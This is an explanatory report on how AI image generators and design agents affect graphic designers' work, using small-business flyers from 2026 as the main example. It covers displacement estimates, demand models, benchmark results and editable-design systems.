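In *Automation and jobs*, Bessen (2019) examined two centuries of data on the American textile, steel and car industries. Jobs at first grew along with productivity because lower prices brought in many more buyers. Once demand was saturated, further automation reduced employment. Whether designers gain or lose therefore depends on how many more commissions clients would place at a lower price.

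Growing demand may not protect current designers, because more competitors are arriving. Adobe estimates that about 12 million Americans are training for creative careers, roughly three times the number of current professionals and students in creative subjects. The estimate comes from an online survey, and many of those people may never look for paid work.

This view is weakest for the smallest jobs. Imas argues that employers gain most from automating jobs with few tasks, because automating the last task saves the whole wage. The same reasoning applies to a $20 flyer on Upwork, where the designer has no other tasks to sell once a tool can fit the client's text into a layout.

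## The view that most AI-made flyers would never have had a paid designer

Many small businesses never paid even $20 for a flyer, because the owner made it at home in Microsoft Paint or Photoshop, or from a template. Some of those owners now use a chatbot. People who hold the third view of image models say that most AI-made flyers come from such owners, and that the number of AI flyers is therefore a poor measure of how many commissions designers have lost.

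### The flyers of 2026

OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image model, Images 2.0, in April 2026, and within months people were complaining that flyers all looked alike. In June, *AI-generated posters don't have to be horrible* (Hartnup, 2026) showed a collage of near-identical posters for village fayres. In July, the technology news site 404 Media published *We Are Living in a 'ChatGPT Flyer Pandemic'*, which describes flyers for surf lessons, a skateboard shop's closing-down sale, friends' parties, Fourth of July barbecues at bars and drug deliveries in Berlin. Milwaukee Record's *Graphic design is my passion* adds examples from restaurants, police departments and church picnics. The wave seems to have been sudden. A reader quoted in 404 Media's *These Are the Worst ChatGPT Flyers You've Sent Us* said they had never seen a local group use an AI-made flyer before 2026.

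The typical AI flyer has large, bright text on a dark background, a picture that AI made or altered, a boxed list of generic icons, short lines radiating from the words, and scattered arrows and tick marks. Hartnup asked ChatGPT for a fayre poster with a clean, unfussy layout and no airbrushed art, and the result still looked much like the others. A request for a completely different style, with the first poster as an example of what to avoid, produced a geometric design in the manner of the Bauhaus, the German art school. The shared look is therefore largely a default, and anyone who counts AI flyers by eye will miss those whose makers asked for something else.

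OpenAI released ChatGPT's poster templates in September, two months after the 404 Media report, so they can't have started the wave, though TechRadar's *Have you noticed AI slop everywhere lately* suggests they may be to blame.

The available figures on volume cover images of every kind. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), people create more than 3 billion images a week with the company's models. The announcement lists flyers among the most popular formats but gives no count. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that multimedia requests rose to 7.8% of ChatGPT messages after the April release, but that category includes analysing and finding media as well as making it. Most images probably have nothing to do with business. Free Press Journal's *India tops ChatGPT Images usage* lists portrait collages, sticker packs and anime-style pictures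 as the popular formats among India's first billion images.

### The complaints

The designer Jill Oliver used ChatGPT to make a parody of AI flyers with the headline "YOUR FLYER LOOKS LIKE GARBAGE". Other designers redo bad AI flyers, some for practice and some to advertise their services, according to Creative Bloq's *Graphic designers are trying to fix people's terrible AI flyers*. When the owner of a coffee shop in a Maryland mall posted a Mother's Day flyer with an AI-made mother and daughter, one person vowed never to return, The Banner reports. In Washingtonian's *This Bagel Shop Used ChatGPT for a Father's Day Promotion* (2026), a hot dog vendor says some food businesses refuse to take part in events that advertise with AI flyers. Viral complaints aren't a measure of how many customers stay away, but researchers have tested this in experiments covered later.

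The backlash doesn't necessarily bring designers any work, because much of it encourages owners to make their own flyers. *Businesses Go Viral for Making Signs Without AI* (Cox, 2026) describes a bar, a café and a library that posted handmade signs saying they would not use AI. Some such posts drew tens of thousands of likes. *Restaurants face backlash over AI posts* (Marier, 2026) reports similar praise for a coffee shop's hand-drawn advertisements in northern Ontario. Graphic designer Carl Carbonell told the Tulsa Flyer (2026) that AI was replacing paid work, but even he responded by planning a free workshop to teach local musicians to make their own flyers with tools such as Canva.

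### What the AI flyers replaced

Some of the best support for this view comes from critics of AI flyers. Matt Wild of the Milwaukee Record mocks businesses that say they use AI because they can't afford a designer. He says people happily made their own flyers for decades. If he is right, AI saved these owners an evening's work, and designers lost no fees. Creative Bloq likewise describes AI flyers as replacing a tradition of amateur design.

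Justin Lockridge, who runs a Milwaukee bowling alley almost alone, gives the fullest account in Milwaukee Record's *I stopped using AI for our regular promo stuff*. He grew up making things with glue sticks, clip art and Paint, and says he could never afford an artist for every tournament and drink special. He drew a mascot and used AI to put it into different scenes. He later decided the results had no personality and went back to making flyers himself. He would not have paid an artist for these flyers whether or not he used AI.

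*Just Because You Made the Poster With AI* (Stillman, 2026) describes a flyer that a volunteer made for a school bake sale. KQED reported that the nonprofit behind Oakland First Fridays, a free monthly arts event, told critics it had no budget to hire artists. Ed Reynoso, who owns a Cuban restaurant in Maryland, told The Banner he was baffled by complaints that his posts took somebody's job: "I'm like, what job? I just created a funny flyer."

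Sometimes the alternative to an AI-made flyer was no flyer. Gina Chersevani, who owns the bagel shops in the Washingtonian article, had lost her husband the previous autumn and didn't want to post anything on Father's Day, but ChatGPT made it easy enough that she did. She also says she works with many artists in her shops, so a business can pay artists for some things and use AI for others.

These accounts are weak evidence about flyers in general. Reporters mostly spoke to owners whom customers had attacked for taking work from artists, and those owners have a reason to say they could never have afforded an artist. Kanti Gouniyal, who opened a juice and bubble tea shop in London, Ontario, says in La Vie Zine's *Some small businesses in London are using AI ads* (2026) that ChatGPT has saved her thousands of dollars. She also says she can't yet afford the $500 to $1,000 that creatives quoted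 for photography and poster design. If she would never have accepted a quote, ChatGPT hasn't saved her that money or taken it from the creatives.

Scott Gordon and Ken Johnson, who own Tulsa Food Court, are a clearer case of displacement. Johnson told the Tulsa Flyer that they can get advertisements out in 12 hours instead of waiting three to seven days for their designers. They evidently had designers, although they may still use them for other work.

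### How many commissions 1,000 AI flyers displace

Let d be the share of AI-made flyers that clients would otherwise have commissioned from a designer, and p the price they would have paid per flyer. For every 1,000 AI-made flyers, designers have lost 1,000 × d commissions and 1,000 × d × p in income.

The table uses three illustrative values of d and three prices: $20 for a cheap flyer on Upwork, $200 for the bakery's flyer and $500 for the lowest quote Gouniyal received, which included photography.

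| d | Lost commissions | Lost income at $20 | Lost income at $200 | Lost income at $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | $400 | $4,000 | $10,000 |
| 10% | 100 | $2,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| 30% | 300 | $6,000 | $60,000 | $150,000 |

Assuming that every AI flyer displaced a $200 commission would put the loss from 1,000 flyers at $200,000, which is 50 times too high if only 2% of them did.

The extremes of the table are less likely than the middle, because d falls as p rises. Many owners might have paid $20 for a flyer, but few would have paid $500. If d were 30% at $20 and 2% at $500, the losses would be $6,000 and $10,000.

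Designers can lose a large share of their work even when d, the share of AI flyers that displaced a designer, is small. In the town from the earlier example, designers lost ten of their 40 commissions while the total number of flyers grew to 180. If an image model made all 150 of the flyers that designers didn't, d is only 6.7%, but designers have lost a quarter of their flyer work. The second figure matters more to them.

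The same distinction helps reconcile this view with the Association of Illustrators' survey, in which 46% of respondents had lost work to AI. Suppose an area has 50 designers and 1,000 AI-made flyers, and d is 2%. If each of the 20 lost commissions would have gone to a different designer, 40% of the designers have lost work, even though 98% of the AI flyers displaced nobody. Illustrators also sell many things besides flyers, so a low d for flyers wouldn't rule out heavy losses in other work, such as book covers.

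The number of lost commissions also depends on how many flyers are made. If one in every 1,000 images made with OpenAI's models were a finished flyer, there would be 3 million a week. If 2% of those would otherwise have gone to a paid designer, designers would lose 60,000 commissions a week worldwide. The one-in-1,000 figure is a guess, and a single flyer may take several attempts, each of which adds to OpenAI's count.

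### When cheaper flyers would create more paid work

Designers can use image models too, and might make up for lost commissions by charging less and selling more. Whether that works depends on how much demand rises when prices fall.

Suppose a designer charges a fixed hourly rate, w, and a flyer takes h hours, so its price is wh. If demand has constant elasticity e, clients buy A × (wh)⁻ᵉ flyers, where A reflects the size of the market. Total paid hours are that number multiplied by h, which makes them proportional to h¹⁻ᵉ. When a tool reduces h, paid hours therefore rise if e is greater than 1, stay the same if e equals 1, and fall if e is less than 1.

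Before AI cut the price of a commissioned flyer from $200 to $125, the town commissioned 40 flyers, which took 320 hours in total. The table shows the effects of the lower price at different elasticities, with figures rounded at the end of the calculation.

| Elasticity (e) | Flyers sold at $125 | Paid hours | Clients' total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 253 | $6,325 |
| 1 | 64 | 320 | $8,000 |
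| 1.5 | 81 | 405 | $10,119 |
| 2 | 102 | 512 | $12,800 |

The large number of AI flyers doesn't prove that e is above 1. On a constant-elasticity curve with any e above zero, sales become very large as the price approaches zero. With an e of 0.5, cutting the price of a flyer from $200 to $1 would raise sales from 40 to 566, while spending would fall from $8,000 to $566. People want many more flyers when they are almost free, but that doesn't show they would buy many more from a designer at $125. Studies of stock-image markets, covered later, have measured how much sales grow when AI-made pictures are introduced.

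The formula also leaves out the work that clients do unpaid. It treats AI as a tool that makes designers faster, but the same tool makes it quicker for owners to do without a designer. Suppose the bakery's owner values an hour of free time at $20 and a designer's flyer at $260. These are the owner's options before and after image models:

| Option | Worth to the owner | Price | Cost of the owner's time | Gain to the owner |
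|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: template, three hours | $100 | $0 | $60 | $40 |
| Before: designer | $260 | $200 | $0 | $60 |
| After: image model, half an hour | $170 | $0 | $10 | $160 |
| After: designer using AI | $260 | $125 | $0 | $135 |

The owner no longer hires the designer, even though the designer's price has fallen by $75 and the designer's flyer is still much better. To win the job back, the designer would have to charge less than $100, which is four hours' pay. The formula would have predicted more sales, because it assumes that only the designer's price has changed. It also counts the owner's half-hour as zero, although writing the text and checking the date are part of what the designer used to charge for.

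### Beginners and small payments

One objection to this view is that the few commissions AI does displace may be worth more to designers than the fee. Carbonell, a designer for almost 20 years, finds work easily through people he knows, but he worries about early-career designers, who need chances to show what they can do. At a d of 2%, 1,000 AI flyers displace 20 commissions, which at eight hours each is four weeks of full-time work for one beginner. Losing a first job can also mean losing later ones. If one in ten first flyers led to $2,000 of further work, a beginner who lost a $200 flyer would lose $400 on average, including the fee.

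Another objection is that many owners did pay somebody, though not much. In The Signal's *AI art is poor quality, ‘tells no story,’ say graphic designers*, Kate Macintosh, a freelance designer in Halifax, Canada, recalls that people started doing many of the smaller jobs themselves when digital photography became popular, and she imagines AI will have the same effect. Owners may also forget small payments. One who gave a student $20 for a flyer two years ago might honestly say that the business never hired a designer, and a survey based on such answers would underestimate d.

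Whether a business's AI-made flyers displace a designer can also change over time. Gouniyal's shop had been open for about two months when she said she couldn't afford professional promotion yet, adding "Maybe in the future." If she keeps using ChatGPT once she can afford a designer, her flyers will start to displace paid work. AI use can also be temporary. Sataua (2026), in *Restaurants have been serving up fake food ads for decades*, describes a Chicago deli that used AI-made sandwich pictures only while it waited for a new sign with real photographs.

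### Data that would reveal d

Researchers could ask owners whether they would have hired a designer, but owners would be guessing, and those who feel guilty about using AI might say no. It would be better to ask how they got their last flyer before they started using AI, and to check the answers against invoices. This would not work for businesses that opened in 2026, because they have no earlier flyer.

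A researcher could roughly estimate lost commissions by taking several designers' client lists for 2025 and counting the clients who had switched to AI flyers a year later. The count would miss new businesses that would have hired a designer if the tools hadn't existed, and it would include clients who switched for another reason, such as a bad experience with the designer.

Chat logs would help with the total number of flyers but not with d. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) sorts AI image requests by purpose, with a category for brand and marketing material that includes logos and brochures. A similar method could count flyers, but people who ask for a bake sale poster rarely mention whether they would otherwise have hired a designer, used Canva or made no poster.

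An experiment would give the most convincing estimate. Researchers could recruit 1,000 small businesses that don't use image models, give a random half of them a subscription and some training, and count the flyers each group commissions and makes with AI over a year. Suppose the businesses with the subscription commissioned 170 flyers and made 600 with AI, while the others commissioned 200 and made 100 with AI after finding the tools on their own. The subscription would have added 500 AI flyers and removed 30 commissions, so d would be 30 ÷ 500, or 6%. The result would apply only to businesses that hadn't yet tried image models. Such businesses may be rare by late 2026, since ChatGPT offers its latest image model to free users. Some of them may also avoid image models because they like their designer.

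## What image generators can and cannot do with layout, copy and branding

An image model can displace a designer only if its output is good enough for the client to use. In 2022, models could draw an attractive croissant for a bakery's flyer but usually misspelled the word "croissant". Models of late 2026 can make the whole flyer with readable small print, but it is still a flat image without editable layers, and its logo, colours and typeface may not quite match the bakery's.

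### How a prompt becomes a picture

Most image models that became popular in 2022 use diffusion. During training, developers add random noise to captioned pictures, and the model learns to estimate that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes part of the estimated noise at each of many steps, using the user's prompt in place of the caption.

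For a pixel with an original value of x, the noisy value is

√a × x + √(1 − a) × ε

where ε is random noise and a falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the developers add more of it. Training reduces the squared difference between the model's estimate of ε and the true value. Suppose x is 0.8, a is 0.25 and ε is −0.4. The noisy value is then about 0.054. If the model estimates the noise at −0.35, solving the equation for x gives 0.71, so the pixel comes out slightly too dark.

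Nobody would notice small errors in the crust of a croissant, but similar errors along the edge of a numeral can turn an 8 into a 3. Early models also had little information about letters. To save computing power, Stable Diffusion, a popular model released in 2022, represented each block of 8 by 8 pixels with four numbers, too few to record the strokes of small type accurately. It also received the prompt as codes for words and parts of words, which contain little information about spelling.

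Autoregressive generation builds a picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones, much as a chatbot writes a sentence. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws*, OpenAI declined to say whether Images 2.0, its April 2026 model, uses diffusion, autoregressive generation or a mixture.

### Planning before drawing

Images 2.0, which software developers know as GPT Image 2, added the ability to search the web for facts and plan the layout before generating an image. Google's Nano Banana Pro already had a similar ability, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation*. Planning matters because a bakery owner's prompt may mention only an opening date and free coffee, so a person or the model still has to choose the headline and leave room for the address.

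OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) lists dense text among the model's main improvements. The model also handles Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Hindi and Bengali much better than its predecessors, and it can generate up to eight matching images from one prompt. At launch, free users got the better text and editing, but image sets, web search and automatic output checks required a subscription starting at $20 a month.

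Within 12 hours, Images 2.0 was 242 points ahead of the runner-up, Google's Nano Banana 2 (Gemini 3.1 Flash Image), on Image Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of pictures. On the usual scale for such ratings, a lead that size means voters would prefer the Images 2.0 picture about 80% of the time.

OpenAI released Images 2.5 in September 2026. The Rundown AI reported that the model's two variants took the top two leaderboard places in early voting, just ahead of GPT Image 2. Images 2.6 followed in November. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), it is 50% faster than before, and people now make 4 billion images a week with the company's models.

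People who vote on Image Arena judge whether a picture looks good, without having to correct a date in it or send it to a printer.

### Graphic-Design-Bench

*Graphic-Design-Bench* (Deganutti, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) tests models on work closer to a designer's. Its 49 tasks cover layout, typography, infographics, templates and animation, and its main set of designs is 989 layouts from a commercial design platform. Each layout comes with a record of every element's position, type and stacking order, and of the text's font, size and colour, so the researchers can compare a model's answer with what the designer did. Models have to interpret existing designs in some tasks and make or change designs in others, for example by producing a variant of a template in a new colour scheme.

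The researchers call a task "mostly solved" if the best model scores above 95%, "partially solved" at 80–95% and "unsolved" below 80%. They chose these thresholds with design experts, because a designer usually has to fix even a few-pixel error by hand. Of 16 groups of layout and typography tasks, they rated seven unsolved, nine partially solved and none mostly solved. But they applied the labels loosely. They rated inserting styled text as partially solved, although the best model used the right typeface less than half the time.

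Two image generators took the tests that required a finished picture:

| Task | Measure | GPT-Image-1.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a layout from a brief | Required text readable and correct | 75.4% | 72.6% |
| Put missing text back into a layout | Correct typeface | 19.0% | 46.8% |
| Put missing text back into a layout | Overlap with the intended text area | 52.3% | 58.0% |
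| Remove the text from a design | Text removed | 95.3% | 94.5% |
| Adapt a layout to a new shape | All text correct | 13 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| Adapt a layout to a new shape | All main elements kept | 3 of 13 | 13 of 13 |

GPT-Image-1.5 dates from December 2025, and OpenAI has since shut it down. Nobody appears to have published scores on this benchmark for GPT Image 2 or its successors, which probably do better on text. The best evidence that some of the problems remain is OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation*, which covers Images 2.6 and still lists limitations in placing text precisely, keeping brand elements consistent and following layouts that need exact positions.

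The benchmark also tested whether language models can read a design. Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text* reports that Images 2.0 can check its own output. That check is useful only if the model reads the layout correctly, and the language models tested did badly. The last column of the table shows how often a program would be right if it always gave the most common answer.

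| Question about an element | Best model | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|
| Is it text, an image, a vector drawing or a group? | 46.1% | 41.5% |
| Is the image rotated? | 80.0% | 84.4% |
| Does the image have a special crop? | 76.9% | 91.8% |
| Is the image in a decorative frame? | 84.6% | 85.0% |

The last column is only a baseline, since always answering "not rotated" would be useless in practice, but it shows that an accuracy of 80% can sound far better than it is. Some of the worst scores may reflect how the models formatted their answers. Every model received the same fixed prompt, and Claude Opus 4.6 got 7.2% on the first question, where random guessing among the four options would get 25%. All of these language models also have newer versions.

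### When the client wants a change

A flat image file of a 1,024 by 1,536 pixel flyer records the colours of about 1.6 million pixels, but not which of them form the date. A designer could retype the date in an editable design, but with a flat image a program has to erase the old date, reconstruct the background behind it and draw the new one in matching letters.

In the benchmark's text-removal test, both generators erased nearly all the text but differed greatly in how well they restored the background. On a colour scale from 0 to 255, the published scores correspond to a typical error of about 8 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and 38 for GPT-Image-1.5. Some of that error may come from resizing, because the researchers had to fit each design to the shapes the models accept. But GPT-Image-1.5 also changed the background colour outside the area it was asked to edit, and both models altered other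 parts of the design.

Newer models can make much more targeted edits. OpenAI says that Images 2.5 lets a user replace one piece of copy while keeping the composition and branding around it. Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) found in early testing that the model allowed more detailed editing and kept people and pets looking more like themselves. With Images 2.6, developers can also let users circle the object they want to change.

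Edits made with an image generator still need checking. OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* warns that repeated edits can change details the user meant to keep. If part of a picture must stay pixel-for-pixel identical, the guide recommends pasting the approved change into the original. That's easy for a designer but may not be for a bakery owner, who could miss that an edit to the date also changed the phone number.

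Adapting a design to a second size is harder, because the elements have to move. Turning the bakery's tall flyer into a square post means shrinking the picture and rearranging the text without leaving anything out. Deganutti and colleagues tried this with 13 layouts, and human reviewers found that GPT-Image-1.5 had kept all the main elements in only three. With so few layouts, its true success rate could be anywhere between about 8% and 50%. Even so, an AI judge picked the model's version over the designer's original in 62% of comparisons. An owner in a hurry could easily miss that an attractive square post lacks the sponsor's logo.

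If the logo is wrong, the owner can upload the correct file, but the model may redraw it instead of copying it. In one of the benchmark's tests, the generators received an element's original image file and had to put it back into a design. The typical error in colour values was about 20 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and 53 for GPT-Image-1.5, yet programs that predict people's preferences gave the designs from GPT-Image-1.5 higher scores. Those scores are the wrong measure for a bank, which needs its actual logo. It is safer to leave a blank space in the generated picture and place the real logo file there with ordinary software.

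OpenAI's newest models can also produce a new logo as an SVG, a file that describes shapes instead of pixels, so a designer can recolour or enlarge it without losing quality. But the models can't accept an SVG as input for an edit, so the designer has to correct the shapes by hand or generate another logo. Systems that build whole editable designs avoid many of these problems by keeping text and pictures separate.

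### Exact wording

According to The Next Web, two years before Images 2.0, ChatGPT produced garbled phrases and invented words when asked for a clean design. The models in the benchmark were much better, but GPT-Image-1.5 still got about a quarter of the required text wrong. The bakery's flyer has four pieces of text: a headline, an offer, a date and an address. If each has a 75.4% chance of being right, independently of the others, all four will be right in only about 32% of attempts.

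The Next Web reports a claimed text accuracy of about 99% for Images 2.0 but doesn't explain how it was measured. If the figure applies to each piece of text, a flyer with four pieces would be entirely correct about 96% of the time. If it applies to each word, a 40-word flyer would contain at least one mistake about a third of the time. Mistakes probably cluster in small or crowded text, so a simple flyer should do better than these estimates and a restaurant menu worse.

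Spelling errors are also less of a problem than these percentages suggest, because the owner can try again. At a success rate of 32%, it takes about three attempts on average to get a correct flyer. OpenAI's price calculator shows an example image at about 2.5 cents, and a complex prompt takes up to two minutes, so three attempts would cost less than ten cents and take up to six minutes. The owner still has to notice the errors, and a plausible but wrong date is harder to spot than a misspelled headline.

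OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* advises users to put the required text in quotation marks, spell unusual names letter by letter and ask for no extra text. It also tells anyone making a slide to check for percentages that the model has added. As spelling improves, invented content may become the bigger risk for a small business, since a generated flyer could advertise a discount that the owner never offered.

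Image generators have also become better at other scripts, but they still make mistakes. *Editable Visual Design* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows a GPT Image 2 design with disordered Chinese characters, though this is a single example, chosen to promote the paper's own system. That system still uses GPT Image 2 for pictures, but a language model writes the page as code so that the text stays real text.

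### Order of importance and alignment

Early models had trouble following layout instructions, so a user who asked for a large headline and a small address might get the reverse. Images 2.6 has a "complexity" setting that controls how much it plans before drawing, which can change what stands out. In OpenAI's example, a picture of a football team celebrating, the low and medium settings put a large banner in front of the players. The high setting moved the banner into the stands and left the team in the foreground.

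The banner would be the better choice for a poster meant mainly to announce the win, so the user still has to decide what matters most. An owner who doesn't may get a flyer in which the offer, the date and the list of pastries all compete for attention, like many of the AI flyers that people complained about in 2026. OpenAI says extra planning may make little visible difference if the prompt already sets the layout, text and style.

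The benchmark doesn't directly test emphasis. The closest measures are scores for general attractiveness, on which the two generators were almost equal. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, version 2.5 improved the layout of infographics, but layouts that are better on average may not suit a particular client's needs.

In one test of alignment, language models had to say where a missing element belonged in a layout. The score was the area shared by the model's box and the designer's, divided by the total area the two boxes covered. The best model averaged 0.24 when one element was missing, which is the score for two boxes of the same size when one is shifted sideways by about 60% of its width. The best score fell to 0.20 when several elements were missing. In one example, the models put the related headings "Jobs" and "About" too far apart or in the wrong order.

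A headline can work on the left or the right, so a different position is not always worse. But the AI judge preferred the best model's layout to the designer's in only about 30% of comparisons. The image generators placed text more accurately when the researchers marked the area for it. The best overlap was 0.58, equivalent to sliding a box by about a quarter of its width, and text often spilled out of the marked area.

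Layout software can align two text boxes exactly with one command, while an image generator places them only approximately. That is usually good enough for a café flyer. But every column in a bank's price list has to line up, and a flat image from a generator would probably take longer to fix than to remake in other software.

### Colours and typefaces

A firm's brand rules may require a particular typeface, but an image model has no font file to load. It draws letters that resemble a typeface in its training pictures, so one of OpenAI's example prompts for Images 2.6 asks for "modern sans-serif typography like Inter". A resemblance may be enough for a start-up's slide, but not for a bank that has paid for its own typeface.

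Before 2025, the main difficulty was producing legible letters in any style. That problem has largely been solved for short text, but reproducing an exact typeface is still difficult. The benchmark figures of 19.0% and 46.8% come from square designs that used Google's free fonts, which should be among the easier cases. However, a program identified the fonts in the generated pictures, and its mistakes may have lowered both figures.

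An AI system that checked the results would not catch all of these errors. GPT-5.4, the best language model at this task, picked the right font from 167 families for 23.7% of text elements. Its estimate of the text colour was within the researchers' tolerance 63.3% of the time. A designer with layout software doesn't need to estimate either, because the program shows the font's name and the colour's code.

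A user can reduce these problems by generating only the picture and adding the words afterwards in Canva or similar software. Exact colours are harder to get right. An image editor can correct a plain background behind a croissant to match the bakery's shade of orange, but shadows and reflections mix the orange with other colours. This would matter more to a company with hundreds of branches than to the bakery, which may not care.

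### Sets of matching pieces

Few campaigns consist of a single picture. The bakery wants a flyer and a social media post, and a children's book needs the same character on every page. With earlier models, users had to prompt each picture separately, and a character's face or clothes could change from one to the next. OpenAI says Images 2.0 can produce "a coherent set of up to eight outputs in one go", according to launch text quoted in PetaPixel's *OpenAI Claims ChatGPT Images 2.0 Can Think* (2026). Eight pictures would cover a small shop's launch but only part of a 32-page picture book.

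For longer projects, OpenAI advises making a reference picture of each recurring character and including it, with the character's description, in every new request. Images 2.6 is better at keeping products and brand details the same from one edit to the next. But OpenAI says its models may occasionally fail to keep recurring characters or brand elements consistent.

An occasional failure matters more in a large set. If each picture has a 95% chance of showing the brand's mascot correctly, all eight pictures in a set would be right 66% of the time. A retailer making 200 versions of an advertisement could expect ten with a faulty mascot, and somebody would have to check all 200 to find them. An editable template avoids most of that work because every version uses the same mascot file.

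### Files for the printer

Resolution was the main obstacle in 2022. Stable Diffusion's standard output was 512 pixels wide, which is only 62 pixels per inch across an A4 page, and printers usually ask for 300. The newest OpenAI models can produce up to 8,294,400 pixels. An A4 page at 300 pixels per inch needs 8,699,840, so the largest A4 picture reaches about 292 pixels per inch, and few customers would notice the difference. An A3 poster gets about 207, which is still acceptable for reading from a distance.

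Image generators have improved less at meeting the other requirements of print. OpenAI's models deliver PNG, JPEG, WebP, SVG or GIF files, but not print-ready PDFs. PNG and WebP files store colours as mixtures of red, green and blue light, so somebody has to convert them to printing inks, and a bright orange on the screen may come out duller on paper. Designs that run to the edge of the page also need a margin for the printer to trim. Without one, trimming may cut into the address.

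Some print shops fix these things for the customer, and a post for social media needs none of this work.

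## Tools that build editable designs, websites and interfaces

Design agents can now produce editable designs instead of flat images. These AI systems plan a design, call other tools, write the files and check their own results. Some assemble separate layers in a design file, such as a Photoshop document. Others write the design as code, and can also make websites and app screens, the best-paid kind of design work.

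### Assembling a file from layers

A Photoshop layer works like a sheet of transparent film with one element of the design on it. *PSDesigner* (Shuai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds a Photoshop file layer by layer. A language model reads the request and lists what the design needs, such as a cake and a headline. The system takes each picture from the internet, a database or an image model, and the language model supplies the text. Another model examines the design so far and uses commands to insert the next element and set its position, opacity and effects. It then checks the result and corrects apparent errors in the same group of layers.

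The researchers trained this model on 10,454 professional Photoshop files with an average of 48 layers each, compared with four or five in the earlier datasets they list. To teach the model to correct designs, they damaged good ones, for example by shifting a layer, and trained it to issue the commands that undo the damage. They also included undamaged designs so that it would learn to leave a good layout alone. The last stage of training rewards the model only for matching the original designer's settings, so an equally good alternative counts as a mistake.

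One test prompt asked for a poster for a bakery's launch event, with a chocolate cake surrounded by cupcakes. OpenCOLE, an older system in the comparison, added the line "Sweet Treats Await!", which the prompt hadn't requested. PSDesigner used only the three words the prompt specified. But it uses an image model to draw some decorative lettering, so a bakery owner could move a headline made this way but not retype it.

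### Writing the design as code

*DesignAsCode* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds designs with the languages of web pages. HTML records what is on a page, and CSS records how it looks. A line of HTML might hold the words "Free coffee on Saturday", while a line of CSS makes them orange and 72 pixels high. Anyone can change either line without affecting the picture behind the words.

Their system starts with a small language model that turns a one-sentence request into a plan. The plan groups the elements, describes each picture and sets the wording, size, typeface and colour of each piece of text. They trained this planner on existing design templates, each paired with a plausible request written by a larger model.

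The system then finds or generates the pictures, and GPT-5 writes the page. To save computing, GPT-5 receives only links to the pictures and their descriptions, so it may put white text over a bright area. A last stage corrects such clashes. A browser displays the page, an image model produces an improved picture of the page, and the language model edits the code to match. The improved picture is only a guide, so the text stays editable.

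On 546 test designs, the system beat the language models that wrote the page directly on seven of eight measures and came just behind GPT-5 on the other, alignment. On 500 more varied designs, it led on six measures. An AI judge scored four of the eight measures, and the competing models date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, still seems to have similar trouble. In one comparison that Ye and colleagues chose for their own paper, it wrote a page with large blank areas and a chaotic layout.

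A Photoshop file suits a client with a designer, who can open it in a familiar program. A page of code is easier to adapt. The DesignAsCode system, for example, can rearrange a tall flyer into a square post without redrawing anything. If the client wants the design on paper, somebody still has to turn the page into a print-ready PDF.

### How an agent would build the bakery's flyer

Editable Visual Design, which Ye and colleagues presented in September 2026, comes from researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent and four universities. It uses GPT-5.6 Sol to plan and write code, and GPT Image 2 to make pictures. For the bakery's flyer, it would go through these steps:

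1. **Plan.** The agent reads the request and settles the text, the size and the style.
2. **Imagined picture.** GPT Image 2 draws what the finished flyer could look like. The owner can reject the idea at this point, before the agent has written any code.
3. **Separate pictures.** The agent notes the colours and composition of the imagined picture, then orders the parts one at a time, such as a background without text and a croissant on its own. No pixels from the imagined picture reach the flyer. If the image model can't supply a transparent background, it draws the croissant on plain green and a script removes the green. This fails if the subject is partly green, as a cake with mint leaves would be.
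4. **Code.** The agent writes the page in HTML and CSS at a fixed size, and marks everything the owner may want to move as a separate layer.
5. **Checks and repair.** A program opens the page in a browser and looks for faults such as text that overflows its box or pictures that fail to load. The agent's model then compares a screenshot with the plan, and the agent repairs any faults in one or two rounds.

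The owner can then double-click the date to change it or drag the croissant to the left. The system also records every step, so a designer who dislikes the result can see whether the problem is in the picture or the layout and start again from that step.

The number of layers depends on the job. A travel poster had six and passed the checks unchanged. A field guide full of small details had 120 layers in 13 groups, and the checks found layout faults that the agent repaired. But as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, a layer count doesn't measure how easily a designer could make the changes they need. If the owner replaces a short headline with a long one, for example, somebody may have to move everything below it.

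The paper presents cases instead of scores, because people disagree about what makes a poster good. A model does the final check in place of a designer. The result also depends on how well the image model designs, since a tidy but ordinary generated picture gives the agent little to work from. Every case is a single page. A brochure or website has to keep the same colours and type sizes from page to page, and the researchers say this is harder for an agent over a long job.

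An editable file would probably save the bakery's designer less time than the generated picture and first layout did, which cut the job from eight hours to five. One of those five hours went on revisions. If the editable file halved that hour, the price at $25 an hour would fall from $125 to $112.50. An owner without a designer gains more, because next year's flyer needs only a new date.

### From a prompt to a website

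A website is made of code, so AI tools can write it directly instead of converting a picture. Several design companies launched tools of this kind in 2025. Figma Make turns a prompt or an existing design into a working prototype, Google's Stitch produces interface designs with their code, and Canva Code makes interactive pieces such as quizzes. General-purpose AI models do similar work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can create a website and then test that all its features work.

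Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also designs in code. In *Claude Fable 5.2 for Designers*, Zieminski (2026) gave it seven graphic and motion design tasks on the day of its release in November 2026. It did best on work that fits a grid, such as posters, logos, icon sets and charts, and it couldn't produce photographs or brushwork. It positioned each element without seeing the result, but it fixed most of the faults after seeing a single screenshot. This is only one blogger's test, but it supports the decision by Liu's and Ye's teams to have a model look at the displayed page before delivery.

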